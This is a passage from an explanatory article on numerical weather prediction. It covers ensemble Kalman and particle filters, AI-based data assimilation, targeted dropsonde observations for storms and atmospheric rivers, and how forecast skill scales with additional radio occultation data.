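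All this is expensive. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, put data assimilation at about 40% of the computing in ECMWF's operational forecasting.

The ensemble Kalman filter, which Fossella and colleagues used to infer velocities from temperatures, estimates the covariances from a set of forecasts, usually 50 to a few hundred at weather centres. If the forecasts with too much pressure in one place also tend to have too much wind in another, the filter treats the two errors as related. It then uses the Kalman formula to move every forecast towards the new readings. The filter requires no adjoint, and its covariances change with the weather, but it still assumes bell-shaped errors.

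Small ensembles also produce false correlations. Among 50 members, two unrelated quantities typically show a correlation of about 0.14 by chance, so a pressure reading in Paris would slightly change the estimated temperature in Tokyo. The false changes from millions of readings would swamp the real corrections. Forecasters therefore use localisation, which multiplies each covariance by a factor that falls from one to zero with distance. This assumes that errors far apart are unrelated, so it also removes any real long-range correlations.

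Morzfeld, Hodyss and Snyder (2015), in *What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us*, tested localisation on a linear problem with up to 500 variables. An ensemble of 50 members gave almost the same error as the exact solution with localisation, but a large error without it. Deleting every correlation did no harm because the variables were independent, but it would do harm in the atmosphere.

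### Errors that die out by themselves

The settled variance above applies only in directions where errors grow. If λ is zero in some direction, each reading adds 1/r to the precision 1/a, and after k readings the variance is roughly r/k. If λ is negative, the error shrinks exponentially even without readings. So eventually, nearly all the remaining error should lie in the directions where errors grow.

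Anna Trevisan and her co-workers designed assimilation methods around this idea before anyone had fully proved it. Bocquet, Gurumoorthy and colleagues (2016) proved it for linear systems with noisy readings and a perfect model, in *Degenerate Kalman filter error covariances and their convergence onto the unstable subspace*. Whatever errors the Kalman filter starts with, its error covariances converge onto the unstable directions, where errors grow, and the neutral ones, where they persist. Most chaotic systems have a neutral direction, because a state slightly ahead of the true one on the same path stays slightly ahead.

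A model may have very few unstable or neutral directions. Carrassi and colleagues cite an atmospheric model with about 100,000 variables and 24 such directions. Their 20-variable model had four. The error of its ensemble Kalman filter dropped sharply once the ensemble had five members, the fewest that can span four directions. Adding more members did not reduce the error further.

In another test, on a ten-variable system with four unstable or neutral directions, four readings aimed at those directions gave nearly the same accuracy as ten readings that covered the whole system. A few well-placed observations can therefore replace many, provided forecasters know where the errors are growing.

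Model error weakens this result, because an imperfect model keeps adding errors in every direction. In some directions, errors shrink on average but grow for short periods, so new errors can become much larger before they decay. In one ten-variable experiment, random noise with a variance of 1 per step built up to an average variance of about 800 in the direction where errors shrink most slowly and 28 in the next slowest. Errors that the filter leaves uncorrected in these directions also spread into the directions it does correct, so it underestimates its own error. This is one reason forecasters routinely inflate the ensemble's covariances slightly.

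Slow processes cause a similar problem. A 36-variable coupled model of the atmosphere and ocean had six unstable or neutral directions, but errors shrank so slowly in ten more that the ensemble had to cover those too. The figure of 24 also comes from a simplified model without thunderstorms, and the real atmosphere has many more directions in which errors grow.

### Why particle filters collapse

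A bell curve is a poor description when the possible outcomes fall into separate groups. If half the forecasts produce a storm and half do not, a Kalman filter may settle on half a storm, which none of the forecasts contained. Particle filters avoid this by representing the probabilities with N complete model states, called particles. Each receives a weight according to how well it fits the readings:

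wᵢ = p(y|xᵢ) / Σⱼ p(y|xⱼ)

The particle filter copies particles with large weights, deletes those with small ones and runs the model forward from the resulting set. With enough particles, it reproduces Bayes' rule for error distributions of any shape, and its sampling error falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of particles.

In large systems, though, one particle takes nearly all the weight. Each particle is a guess at the weather of the whole globe, and one that is accurate over Europe may well be wrong over Asia. Suppose there are 100 independent regions and half the particles are acceptable in each. Then only one particle in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, is acceptable everywhere. No ensemble small enough to run would contain such a particle, but the weights must add up to one, so the least bad particle gets almost all the weight. The filter then fills the ensemble with copies of it and loses all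 information about the uncertainty in its estimate.

Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, worked out why. The logarithm of p(y|x) is a sum with one term per independent reading, so with d readings it varies among the particles by an amount proportional to √d, roughly along a bell curve. Call the standard deviation τ. As *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) explains, the best two of N draws from a standard bell curve typically lie about 1/√(2 ln N) apart. The weights are exponentials of these values, so the largest exceeds the second largest by a factor of about

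exp(τ / √(2 ln N))

For 200 independent variables, each measured once by an instrument whose error equals the forecast's, τ is about 22. The factor is then about 400 with 1,000 particles and still about 70 with a million.

In Bengtsson and colleagues' simulations, the largest weight moved towards one even when they raised the number of particles from 316 for 10 variables to 100,000 for 100 variables. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (Bickel, Li and Bengtsson, 2008) proved that for bell-shaped errors the largest weight always approaches one unless the number of particles grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (Snyder, Bengtsson and colleagues, 2008) estimated from simulations that the 200-variable problem requires at least 10¹¹ particles.

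### When better data make the calculation harder

Snyder and colleagues also found that the required ensemble grows exponentially with τ², the variance of the observations' log-likelihood, and not with the number of variables as such. Morzfeld and colleagues give a formula for τ² when errors are bell-shaped. Averaged over the possible readings, it becomes

τ² = Σⱼ (qⱼ + 3qⱼ²/2)

where qⱼ is the forecast's error variance divided by the instrument's, for reading j. A reading as uncertain as the forecast contributes 2.5. Halving the instrument's typical error raises q from 1 to 4 and the contribution to 28. Twice as many independent readings double τ². Better data would improve the exact answer, but they also rule out more of the particles, so the filter collapses sooner.

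Carrassi and colleagues expected that discarding readings in the shrinking directions would help a particle filter, but in their ten-variable system, more readings never made the filter worse, whatever the size of the ensemble. They attribute this to the particles having already converged in the shrinking directions, so that a reading there fitted all of them equally well and left their weights unchanged. They conclude that the number of particles needed depends on the number of unstable and neutral directions. Three other groups had reported success from discarding readings, and it is unclear whether differences between the experiments explain the disagreement.

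The one-variable Kalman filter suggests that sharper instruments need not be a lasting problem either. Once the filter has settled, the forecast variance just before each reading is r(e^(2λΔt) − 1). Dividing by r gives q, which therefore depends on how often readings come but not on their accuracy. A sharper instrument should then cause trouble mainly at first, before the particles have drawn closer together, or if model error keeps spreading them apart. Weather models have plenty of model error, so the problem would persist for them.

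### Ways round the collapse

The most developed remedy is to localise the particle filter as well. Rebeschini and van Handel (2013), in *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?*, divided the map into blocks and weighted the particles separately in each block, using only the readings from that block. A particle can then supply the weather over Europe without having to be right about Asia. They proved that the error at any point is at most

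C (e^(−βD) + e^(γB)/√N)

where D is the point's distance from the edge of its block, B is the number of grid points in the largest block, and C, β and γ are constants. Neither the size of the whole map nor the running time appears in the formula. Larger blocks leave fewer points near an edge, where the method ignores relevant readings next door. But each extra grid point in a block multiplies the required number of particles by a fixed factor.

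The proof requires that the model include enough randomness at every step and that neighbouring points influence one another only weakly. A deterministic weather model does not meet the first condition. Rebeschini and van Handel call their result a proof of concept and leave its practical value open.

The routine success of the ensemble Kalman filter is a better reason for optimism. Morzfeld and colleagues point out that this filter can be rewritten as a particle filter, and that its weights then collapse too. It still works because the weights depend on the total error across the globe, while forecasters mostly care about the error in each place. That error is small, even though the errors in millions of places add up to a very large total. Forecasters therefore lose little by giving up on exact probabilities for the whole globe.

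Working only in the unstable and neutral directions also shrinks the problem, but those directions change with the weather, and recomputing them takes about as much computation as the method saves. The particle filter may still need many particles. In a ten-variable test by Carrassi and colleagues, it beat the ensemble Kalman filter but took 800 particles to reach its best accuracy, compared with 30 members for the Kalman filter. If each of the model's four unstable and neutral directions multiplies the number of particles needed by the same factor, a model with 24 such directions would need about 10¹⁷. This is a crude extrapolation, but it suggests that 24 directions are too many without localisation.

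Score-based filters don't use weights. They adapt a technique from AI image generators, in which a neural network turns noise into a plausible picture through many small steps. The score is the direction in which a state becomes more probable. In the filter, a network learns scores from an ensemble of forecasts. The filter adds a term for the readings and moves every sample step by step towards states that fit both the forecasts and the readings, so no sample has to match the readings by chance.

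Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forward Processes for Score-Based Nonlinear Data Assimilation in High Dimensions*, tested such a filter on simulated two-dimensional turbulence. The largest test had a 512 × 512 grid and about 520,000 variables, with readings at only a sparse set of points. Using ten samples, the filter had a typical error of 0.13, compared with 0.18 for an ensemble Kalman filter with 250 members, and took about a tenth of the computing time, excluding the network's initial training. Two earlier score-based filters were numerically unstable at this size. The new filter had its largest advantage in a smaller test, with about 33,000 variables, in which the instruments recorded a function of the flow's speed but not its direction. Its error was 0.23, compared with 0.96 for the better of two Kalman filters.

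These systems are far too large for an ordinary particle filter. But the filter tested here used the flow's exact equations, and the tests did not check whether the spread of its ten samples matched the real uncertainty. Getting that spread right is much of what exact Bayesian inference would add, so the tests show that the filter improves the estimate but not that it solves the full problem. Gupta and colleagues note that global weather versions of the approach have so far run only on synthetic observations. One obstacle is that the method requires a formula for the radiation a satellite would measure in any given state of the atmosphere, which is hard to get right.

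### AI systems that learn the whole step

Several AI systems learn to turn readings directly into a map of the atmosphere, without explicitly using Bayes' rule. Gupta and colleagues built one of them, HealDA, at NVIDIA with American government and research partners. It was trained on ERA5 and doesn't start from a previous forecast. It takes in 24 hours of satellite, balloon, aircraft and buoy data, about 10 million numbers, and returns the global state on a grid of about 100 km in under a second on one graphics processor. ECMWF's ensemble of analyses takes about an hour on some 1,800 computing nodes.

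They then ran existing AI forecast models from HealDA's states and from ERA5's, without retraining the models. Forecasts from HealDA's states were behind those from ERA5's by 12 to 18 hours with FourCastNet 3, about 12 hours with Aurora and 18 to 24 hours with FengWu. The error curves were nearly parallel, so HealDA's errors started larger but grew at about the same rate. Its starting errors in upper-air winds and temperatures were 50–100% larger than the difference between ECMWF's operational analysis and ERA5. If errors double daily, the horizon formula gives a loss of 14 to 24 hours, close to what the forecasts showed.

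Weather centres have typically needed about a decade of conventional development to gain a day, so even a loss of less than a day matters. Other AI systems start from larger errors, as the table shows for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface.

| System | Starting error | Error after five days |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 2.7 m | 29 m |
| HealDA with FourCastNet 3 | 4.8 m | 33 m |
| Aardvark | 6.3 m | 46 m |
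| FuXi Weather | 8.2 m | 40 m |
| XiChen | 10 m | 50 m |

The comparison is rough because the top two rows average many forecasts, which lowers the five-day error, while the others are single forecasts. The test years and grids also differ. Scoring can also mislead. Huracan, another AI system, matched or beat ECMWF's ensemble on most measures in its developers' tests, but they scored each system against its own analysis. Gupta and colleagues show that the choice of reference can shift apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours, usually in favour of the system with the blurrier analysis.

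HealDA's main weakness was in the largest weather patterns, which it reproduced much better for a year in its training data than for a new one. Twenty years of weather contain only about 7,300 days, and each day provides one example of the global pattern. This shortage affects AI forecast models less because the weather at any point depends only on its surroundings a few hours earlier, so one map provides many separate examples. Conventional systems start from a previous forecast, but giving one to an early version of HealDA improved its starting states by only about 10%. Gupta and colleagues think more training data would help most, and cite an AI climate model that overfitted far less with 100 years of simulated data than with 10. Even with more data, a system trained to copy ERA5 can hardly become more accurate than ERA5.

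### Information or computation

Particle filters collapse because of how they compute the estimate, which is by guessing complete states at random and keeping those that fit the readings. The readings contain the information, and if the calculation were exact, extra readings couldn't make the estimate worse on average.

Nobody has carried out the exact calculation for a full weather model, so the forecast time lost to the approximations is unknown. The loss may be small when errors are nearly bell-shaped, since the localised Kalman filter almost matched the exact answer in the linear test. Better inference would probably help more with storms, clouds and rain, where errors are far from bell-shaped. If errors double daily and better inference halved the error of today's analyses, it would add about a day to the forecast, as much as halving the error of every instrument.

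Even unlimited computing power would not reduce the error the Kalman filter settles at, because the filter is already exact for its one-variable problem. Reducing that error takes more frequent, more numerous or more accurate readings.

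## Choosing where to measure

Forecasters can also choose where to take readings. A few that target the directions in which errors grow can replace many. Meteorologists have tried this approach, called targeted observation, in the real atmosphere since 1997. They pick a forecast that matters, such as one for a storm due to reach California in three days, and compute where an error in the starting state would degrade the forecast most. They send an aircraft there to release dropsondes, instrument packages that measure wind, temperature, humidity and pressure as they fall by parachute. Thorpe's *Predictability and Targeted Observations* traces the idea to a meeting of the US Weather Research Program in October 1994.

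### Finding the sensitive region

A place is worth measuring if the estimate of the starting state is likely to be wrong there and an error there would grow as the forecast runs. The three main methods weight these two conditions differently.

Adjoint sensitivity starts from one number J, such as the rain that will fall on Oregon in three days. Small changes δxᵢ in the starting values change J by

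δJ = Σᵢ (∂J/∂xᵢ) δxᵢ

Changing hundreds of millions of starting values one at a time, to see how each affects a forecast, would take a separate forecast for each value. The adjoint program used in 4D-Var computes the derivatives of a forecast quantity, such as rainfall, with respect to all the starting values in one backward run. *West Coast Forecast Challenges and Development of Atmospheric River Reconnaissance* (Ralph, Cannon and colleagues, 2020) gives these derivatives as millimetres of rain per extra gram of water vapour in each kilogram of air. A map of them shows where an error of a given size would change the rain forecast most, but not how likely an error of that size is.

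Singular vectors are the patterns of starting error that grow fastest over a set period, often two days. Let M be the linear approximation of the model that turns a small starting error e into a forecast error, and let P keep only the part of that error inside the region of interest. The leading singular vector is the pattern e that maximises

‖PMe‖² / ‖e‖²

where ‖·‖² is an energy calculated from errors in wind, temperature and pressure. In this basic form, all starting errors of equal energy count as equally likely. Hessian singular vectors use a different denominator, based on the estimated errors of the analysis, and so favour patterns that the existing instruments could have missed.

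The ensemble transform Kalman filter ranks possible flights. It uses an ensemble to estimate how much the dropsondes from each flight track would reduce the variance of the forecast. For a single reading, the reduction is

c² / (p + r)

where p is the forecast variance at the measuring site, r is the instrument's error variance, and c is the covariance between the site and the later storm. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.5 and the instrument is as uncertain as the forecast. The reading then removes an eighth of the variance in the storm forecast, or about 6% of its typical error. Even a perfect reading of that quantity would remove only 13%.

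Thorpe describes a simulated test of the Hessian method on Lothar, the storm that devastated parts of France on 26 December 1999. Researchers added 40 artificial soundings to a poor forecast in each of 14 test regions. Soundings in the region chosen using the singular vectors reduced the error almost as much as soundings in the best possible region. But the same model produced both the "true" storm and the forecasts, so the test left out model error.

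### Early gains and a null result

The Fronts and Atlantic Storm-Track Experiment (FASTEX) used these methods over the North Atlantic in January and February 1997. In tests with ECMWF's model, dropsonde data cut forecast errors over north-west Europe by about 15% on average and 37% at best. Other groups found that the data often had little effect and sometimes made forecasts worse.

The North Pacific Experiment (NORPEX) followed a year later, with about 700 dropsondes from 38 missions. Langland (1999) reports in *The North Pacific Experiment (NORPEX-98)* that the dropsondes and extra satellite winds together cut two-day forecast errors over western North America by about 10%. The dropsondes usually helped less when the model already had the full set of satellite winds.

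The American weather agency NOAA then set up the Winter Storm Reconnaissance programme. Szunyogh, Toth and colleagues (2000) reported in *The effect of targeted dropsonde observations during the 1999 winter storm reconnaissance* that the dropsondes improved 18 of 25 forecasts in that year's trial and made five worse. The largest errors in surface pressure fell by 10–20%. Toth and Szunyogh calculated that new observing systems had taken about 25 years to cut two-day errors by 10% across the northern hemisphere, while about 30 dropsondes every other day had achieved the same reduction. The comparison favours the dropsondes, because it counts their effect only in the regions they were meant to help. NOAA made the programme operational in 2001, and the 27 flights that winter again cut errors by about 10%.

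A decade later the gain had disappeared. In *Impact of Targeted Winter Storm Reconnaissance Dropwindsonde Data on Mid-latitude Numerical Weather*, Hamill, Yang and colleagues (2013) ran a data-denial experiment, repeating the same forecasts with and without data from 776 dropsondes released on 98 flights between January and March 2011. Both sets of forecasts used ECMWF's system and all its other observations.

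The dropsonde data made about as many forecasts worse as better, and the average difference was not statistically significant, either near the expected storms or over North America as a whole. Rain forecasts for the United States did not improve significantly either. Cases that forecasters had marked as high priority seemed to benefit no more than the others. The researchers checked the forecasts against analyses that included the dropsonde data, which should, if anything, have slightly favoured the forecasts that used the data at short lead times.

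The World Meteorological Organization's research programme THORPEX had meanwhile tested targeting with many kinds of instruments. Richardson reviews its campaigns in *The THORPEX Legacy*. The first, over the Atlantic in late 2003, combined 277 dropsondes with extra balloons, ship soundings and some 23,000 reports from commercial aircraft. About twice as many forecasts improved as got worse, but the overall benefit was small. An 11-month European trial in 2008 showed that weather services could run such a system routinely. They launched 87% of the 1,402 extra balloons that forecasters requested. *A Review of Targeted Observations* (Majumdar, 2016) reports that targeting outside the tropics typically reduces forecast errors by less than 10% on average.

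### Why the gains shrank

Hamill and colleagues suggest that the observing network had become denser, that assimilation had improved, and that a handful of dropsondes could not cover the sensitive area. The best evidence on the first point is an earlier ECMWF experiment, described in *The value of targeted observations* (Buizza, 2007). The researchers ran forecasts for 183 winter and summer cases, withholding different parts of the ocean data. They compared target areas, computed from singular vectors every 12 hours, with randomly placed areas of the same size. The table gives the average two-day error in the 500 hPa height over North America in winter 2003–04.

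| Pacific observations used | Forecast error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 m |
| Random area only | 23.2 m |
| Fixed target area only | 21.8 m |
| Updated target area only | 19.9 m |
| All except the updated target area | 18.1 m |
| All except a random area | 17.1 m |
| All | 17.0 m |

With no other observations over the ocean, observing the target area added 13.5 hours of forecast time, compared with 7.7 hours for a random area. This was 72% of the improvement available from the whole Pacific network. Removing the target area's observations from the full network reduced forecast time by only two hours, and removing a random area's reduced it by about 20 minutes. Areas chosen using singular vectors were still better than random ones, but the other instruments had left little error there to correct.

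Extra observations of the same kind would probably add less than those two hours, because each further observation contributes less than the one before. A few dropsondes are also far fewer than the observations already made in a target area. The 2011 result is therefore about what we would expect from this experiment, although a gain of 1 or 2% could go undetected in 98 cases with such variable results. Buizza's figures also cast doubt on Thorpe's estimate that the 10% error reduction in 2001 was worth 12 hours, since they imply about five.

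The advantage of targeting also depended on region and season. For forecasts over Europe in summer, data from the target areas alone cut the error by 28.6%, compared with 27.3% for data from random areas. Buizza suggests that, at least over the Pacific, targeting works better in winter because the fastest-growing errors are then more concentrated in the storm track.

Better assimilation can reduce the value of new data by extracting more information from earlier observations. In ECMWF's experiment, removing the ocean observations did less harm under 4D-Var than under 3D-Var, a simpler predecessor. But better assimilation can also make each dropsonde more useful. Some of the most encouraging FASTEX results came from ECMWF's relatively advanced system. Schindler, Weissmann and colleagues note in *The Impact of Dropsonde and Extra Radiosonde Observations during NAWDEX in Autumn* that newer systems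 have better estimates of forecast errors, which should increase the effect of each observation. Assimilation therefore explains less of the decline than the denser network does.

Poor coverage probably mattered too. The 2011 flights released only about eight dropsondes each. Langland (2005) noted in *Issues in targeted observing* that most campaigns covered their target areas only partly. In the 2003 THORPEX campaign, planners often had no instrument to send into the target area, and the uncertainty had often shrunk by the time extra readings arrived two or three days later. Researchers could measure the effect of coverage by leaving out the data collected by one or two aircraft on missions that used three.

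### Tropical cyclones

Targeting has a better record with tropical cyclones. Majumdar finds that it usually improved track forecasts, and Ralph and colleagues cite error reductions of up to 20–40%, depending on the forecasting system. ECMWF gained less, perhaps because its forecasts were already better and it used satellite data more effectively. During a 2008 THORPEX campaign in the western Pacific, dropsondes released near a cyclone were the most useful, which makes sense because the winds around a cyclone steer it. Dropsondes released in remote sensitive areas or in the storm's core helped less.

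Observations of these storms can also improve forecasts far away, after the storms leave the tropics and disturb the westerly winds. Over eight days in August 2005, withholding data from the target areas raised two-day forecast errors over Europe by 12.9%, compared with 2.1% for random areas. Schindler and colleagues found a similar pattern for autumn 2016 by withholding 724 dropsondes and 471 extra balloon soundings from ECMWF's model. The observations reduced errors over the North Atlantic and Europe by 1–3% on average, but by up to 30% in some periods. The largest reductions involved Tropical Storm Karl and Hurricanes Matthew and Nicole. Forecasts of storm tracks did not clearly improve, but the experiment covered few storms and, of the dropsondes, withheld only those north of 25°N.

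### Atmospheric rivers

*The Operational Transition from Winter Storms Reconnaissance (2014) to Winter Season Reconnaissance* (Parrish, 2020) describes how NOAA's winter flights now concentrate on atmospheric rivers. These long, narrow bands of moist air cause 84% of flood damage in the western United States. A forecast made a day ahead can misplace their landfall by more than 200 km, while many river basins in the region are less than 100 km across. Most of the moisture lies below about 3 km, often under cloud that satellites cannot measure through well.

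Atmospheric River Reconnaissance began in 2016 under the Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes (CW3E) in San Diego. Its planners choose targets using adjoint and ensemble methods, which often select the edges of the moist band. The flights also cover the target more thoroughly than the 2011 flights did. Up to three aircraft fly at once, each releasing an average of 25 dropsondes, and since 2020 they have sampled the same river on consecutive days when possible. In four cases from 2018, each dropsonde observation had about twice the effect of one from the North American balloon network.

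DeHaan, Wilson and colleagues tested how dropsondes from 22 missions in 2019 and 2020 affected forecasts in ECMWF's model and the American global model, GFS (*Impacts of Dropsonde Observations on Forecasts of Atmospheric Rivers and Associated Precipitation*). Forecasts of vapour transport, which combines moisture and wind, generally improved significantly in both models. Rain forecasts improved less consistently. Later results come from CW3E's *Impacts of atmospheric river reconnaissance dropsondes on ECMWF Integrated Forecasting System precipitation* (2025) and *Evaluation of GFSv16 for Near-Real-Time Data Impact Studies During the Atmospheric River* (2026), and from NOAA's data-denial runs.

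| Winter | Model | Effect of the dropsondes |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GFS | Rain errors 20–40% lower in high-impact cases in Washington and Oregon |
| 2023 | GFS | Improvements of about 12% in some regions |
| 2023 and 2024 | ECMWF | Better rain forecasts for the western US up to four days ahead, except around day two |
| 2024 | GFS | Rain forecasts for the West 1.6–3.2% better over 40 missions |
| 2026 | GFS | Errors in vapour transport at the West Coast 3.6–6.9% lower |

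The agreement between the two models is more convincing than any single percentage. In 2023, both showed two periods of improvement over California, the second larger than the first. CW3E suspects that this reflects flights from two bases, in California and Hawaii. The organisations that run the programme also did much of the evaluation, and they scored many regions, lead times and amounts of rain, so some of the largest gains are probably due to luck. The seasonal averages are more reliable, and those for 2024 and 2026 fall within Majumdar's range of less than 10%. Atmospheric River Reconnaissance has therefore made small gains more consistent, but it has not matched the 10–20% gains of the early campaigns.

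### When place matters more than number

Targeted measurements help most where existing observations are sparse, as they were over the Pacific in the 1990s and still are under thick cloud. They also help when the forecast depends on a small area that aircraft can cover. Elsewhere, many ordinary readings may help more. Hamill and colleagues cite evidence that much of the improvement in one-day forecasts comes from many observations that each have a small effect. They recommend using satellites for targeting, by scanning sensitive regions more often and assimilating more of the data collected there.

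In ECMWF's Pacific experiment, a fixed area based on the season's average targets provided a little under half of the advantage that targets updated daily had over random areas. Permanent instruments in the storm track could therefore capture part of the benefit without flight planning, but sensors that could move freely would do better. In a simulated flow with drifting vortices, *Adaptive Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Data and Model Fusion of Complex Nonlinear* (2026) found that choosing 50 new sensor sites at every step worked better than keeping the sites fixed, and that the advantage grew with the forecast horizon.

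A more accurate starting state does not always make a forecast much better. When NOAA withheld all drifting-buoy data in winter 2025–26, errors in sea-level pressure were 15.4% larger at the start but only about 3% larger after two days. Either the errors that the buoys corrected would have grown little, or errors from other sources soon exceeded them.

### Gradients from AI models

AI weather models make sensitive regions much easier to compute because they need no specially written adjoint. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) reports that this cuts a sensitivity calculation from days or weeks on a supercomputer to minutes or hours on a graphics processor. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather* (2026) uses FuXi in this way to find the starting errors that most affect tropical cyclones.

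However, these gradients may identify the wrong places to measure. A model can forecast accurately and still misjudge how one variable affects another, so *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) checks AI gradients against a true adjoint in simulated convection. Vonich and Hakim note that AI models quickly damp small-scale noise in the starting state, which can make errors there seem harmless. Rain is a particular concern for atmospheric rivers, and NOAA's AI model, AIGFS, still forecasts it poorly, partly because heavy rain is rare in the training data.

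Conventional adjoints have limits too. Vonich and Hakim cite 2005 work in which Lars Isaksen and colleagues used one to compute corrections to starting states. Different ways of scoring the forecast produced very different corrections with similar benefits, and the corrections often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse. These problems matter less for targeting than for correcting the analysis directly, because the dropsondes measure the actual state once the aircraft arrives.

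Fast AI models could also run far larger ensembles. With 5,000 members instead of 50, chance correlations would shrink from about 0.14 to 0.014, so forecasters could detect weaker correlations between conditions at distant places and a later storm. But if the correlation is 0.14 and the instrument is as uncertain as the forecast of what it measures, a reading removes only about 1% of the variance in the storm forecast.

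Better maps of sensitive regions are therefore unlikely to restore the early gains by themselves. Hamill and colleagues note that researchers generally do not regard the targeting method as the main problem. Faster calculations do not put more aircraft in the right place, but they would be more useful for satellites and other instruments that forecasters can redirect within hours.

Data from these flights may also help train AI models. ECMWF plans to add field-campaign data to the training set for models that learn directly from observations. Dropsondes could then help correct a model's rules as well as its starting state, provided that what it learns from a few storms also holds elsewhere.

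## How much weather forecasts have gained from more observations

Targeted flights add a few readings to a network that has been growing for decades. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) found that forecasts three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of skill per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier.

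The horizon formula predicts a steady gain like this if the starting error shrinks by the same factor every decade. If errors double every 1.5 to 2.3 days, gaining a day per decade requires cutting the starting error by 26–37% each decade. But weather centres also improved their models, assimilation and computers over the same period, each of which can lengthen forecasts without new instruments.

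### Observations, models and computing

A reanalysis helps to separate these causes. It uses the same model and assimilation system for every year, so any improvement over the years in forecasts started from it must come from better observations. In 2013, Magnusson and Källén compared forecasts from ERA-Interim, the ECMWF reanalysis that preceded ERA5, with ECMWF's operational forecasts. In the northern hemisphere, the ERA-Interim forecasts improved much less from the 1980s onwards, so most of the operational gain there came from better models and assimilation. Faster computers contributed to both by allowing finer grids and methods such as 4D-Var, so computing is not counted as a separate cause.

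The southern hemisphere gained more from observations than the northern. It is mostly ocean, with few places to launch weather balloons, and for a long time its forecasts were much worse. *Recent Developments in the Assimilation of Satellite Observations at ECMWF* (Thépaut and Bauer, 2008) reported that southern forecasts had improved dramatically in five years and by then had about the same skill as northern ones, and credited both better models and fuller use of satellite data. Satellites had measured the southern atmosphere since the 1970s, but weather centres only learned to assimilate the radiation measurements directly in the 1990s. Much of the catch-up thus came from using a kind of data that already existed, and it required both the satellites and the new methods.

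The latest improvement needed no new instruments. In February 2025 ECMWF began running an AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one, and reported that it was up to 20% better on some measures. Both models start from the same analysis of current conditions, though AIFS was also trained on a record of past observations. At the error growth rates above, a 20% cut in error would extend forecasts by 12 to 18 hours, at least half of what a decade of earlier work usually added.

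### Adding one kind of data in measured doses

Radio occultation gives a cleaner measure of the effect of adding data, because researchers can vary the number of observations and leave everything else unchanged. A satellite in low orbit receives signals from GPS and other navigation satellites as those satellites rise or set behind the Earth. The atmosphere bends the signals by an amount that depends on the air's pressure, temperature and humidity, so each rising or setting yields a vertical profile of the air.

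Harnisch, Healy and colleagues (2013), in *Scaling of GNSS radio occultation impact with observation number*, studied how the benefit of radio occultation profiles changes with their number. They added between 2,000 and 128,000 simulated profiles a day to the real observations from all other instruments. They ran ten parallel assimilations with slightly different errors and used the spread among the results to estimate the error of the analysis. With 16,000 profiles a day, the spread in temperature above the 500 hPa level fell by 20–30% in the northern hemisphere and 30–40% in the southern. Below that level it fell by less than 10%. The first 16,000 profiles generally achieved at least half the gain of 128,000.

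The gain kept growing as more profiles were added, but the method partly guarantees this. It assumes that all profiles have independent errors, so each additional profile reduces the calculated spread, even if it only repeats what earlier profiles measured. Harnisch and colleagues checked for repetition by running 64,000 profiles with twice the usual error variance. If the extra profiles had only averaged away noise, the spread would have matched that of 32,000 profiles with the usual error variance. It was lower, so the denser network was still measuring something new.

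Real data later supported the method, at least in one region. Lonitz and Healy (2021) studied about 9,000 extra profiles a day that became available to ECMWF in 2020. Forecast error at 100 hPa in the tropics, about 16 km up, fell in proportion to the spread.

A larger test followed with ROMEX, an international experiment that gathered about 35,000 real profiles a day from September to November 2022, roughly three times as many as weather centres were then using. Many came from commercial satellites whose data the centres had not bought. In *Impact Study of Increased Radio Occultation Observations during the ROMEX Period*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2025) ran an American forecasting system for one month with none of these profiles, then with about 8,000, 20,000 and 35,000 a day. They compared its six-hour forecasts with balloon readings. The table shows the reduction in temperature error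 at 200 hPa, about 12 km up, where the profiles helped most. It also shows two curves that pass through the first and last measured values, one logarithmic and one a power law in which the gain grows as N^0.51.

| Profiles per day | Measured | Logarithmic | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 20,000 | 5.3% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 35,000 | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 70,000 | – | 8.5% | 9.7% |
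| 140,000 | – | 10.2% | 13.8% |

Three measurements are too few to show which curve fits better. The next doubling would cut the error by a further 1.7 percentage points on the logarithmic curve and 2.9 on the power law. The logarithmic curve is wrong for small numbers of profiles, because its benefit falls to zero at about 2,200, and Harnisch and colleagues found a clear benefit from 2,000. For large numbers, simulations by Privé and colleagues in 2022 suggest that even the logarithmic curve may eventually overestimate the benefit. Bowler and Lewis (2026), in *Experiments with a large number of GNSS-RO observations through the ROMEX collaboration*, report that forecasts in those simulations kept improving up to 100,000 profiles a day, but more slowly after 50,000. Privé and colleagues guessed that the benefit might run out at around 150,000.

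The American test probably overstates what the profiles would add to a full network, because its only satellite radiation measurements came from two types of microwave instrument. The gains also shrank as the forecasts went further ahead. Going from 8,000 to 20,000 profiles improved the starting temperatures by more than 8% at some heights in the tropics and northern hemisphere, but improved the five-day forecasts by less than 1%. In the southern hemisphere, an initial gain of over 10% shrank to 2–3%. The percentage gains would have shrunk much less if the extra profiles had mainly corrected errors that grow. Wind was a partial exception, because the improvement in wind forecasts in the lower atmosphere of the northern hemisphere peaked after two days, even though radio occultation does not measure wind.

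### When more data made forecasts worse

At the Met Office, Britain's weather service, Bowler and Lewis first found that the full ROMEX data made many forecasts worse. Between about 7 and 30 km up, the measured bending was on average about 0.05% smaller than the model predicted. The predicted bending at any height also depends on the air below, so the assimilation system could reduce the mismatch by lowering the pressure in the lower atmosphere. The 500 hPa height in the analysis then became too low.

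A mismatch that small had done little harm when there were fewer profiles. The assimilation system treats the profiles' errors as independent, so it gives 35,000 profiles far more weight than 8,000. But an error common to every profile does not average out, as with the thermometers from one factory, so it gets more weight too. Bowler and Lewis note that the mismatch was similar for most groups of satellites, which suggests that it comes from the model rather than the satellites.

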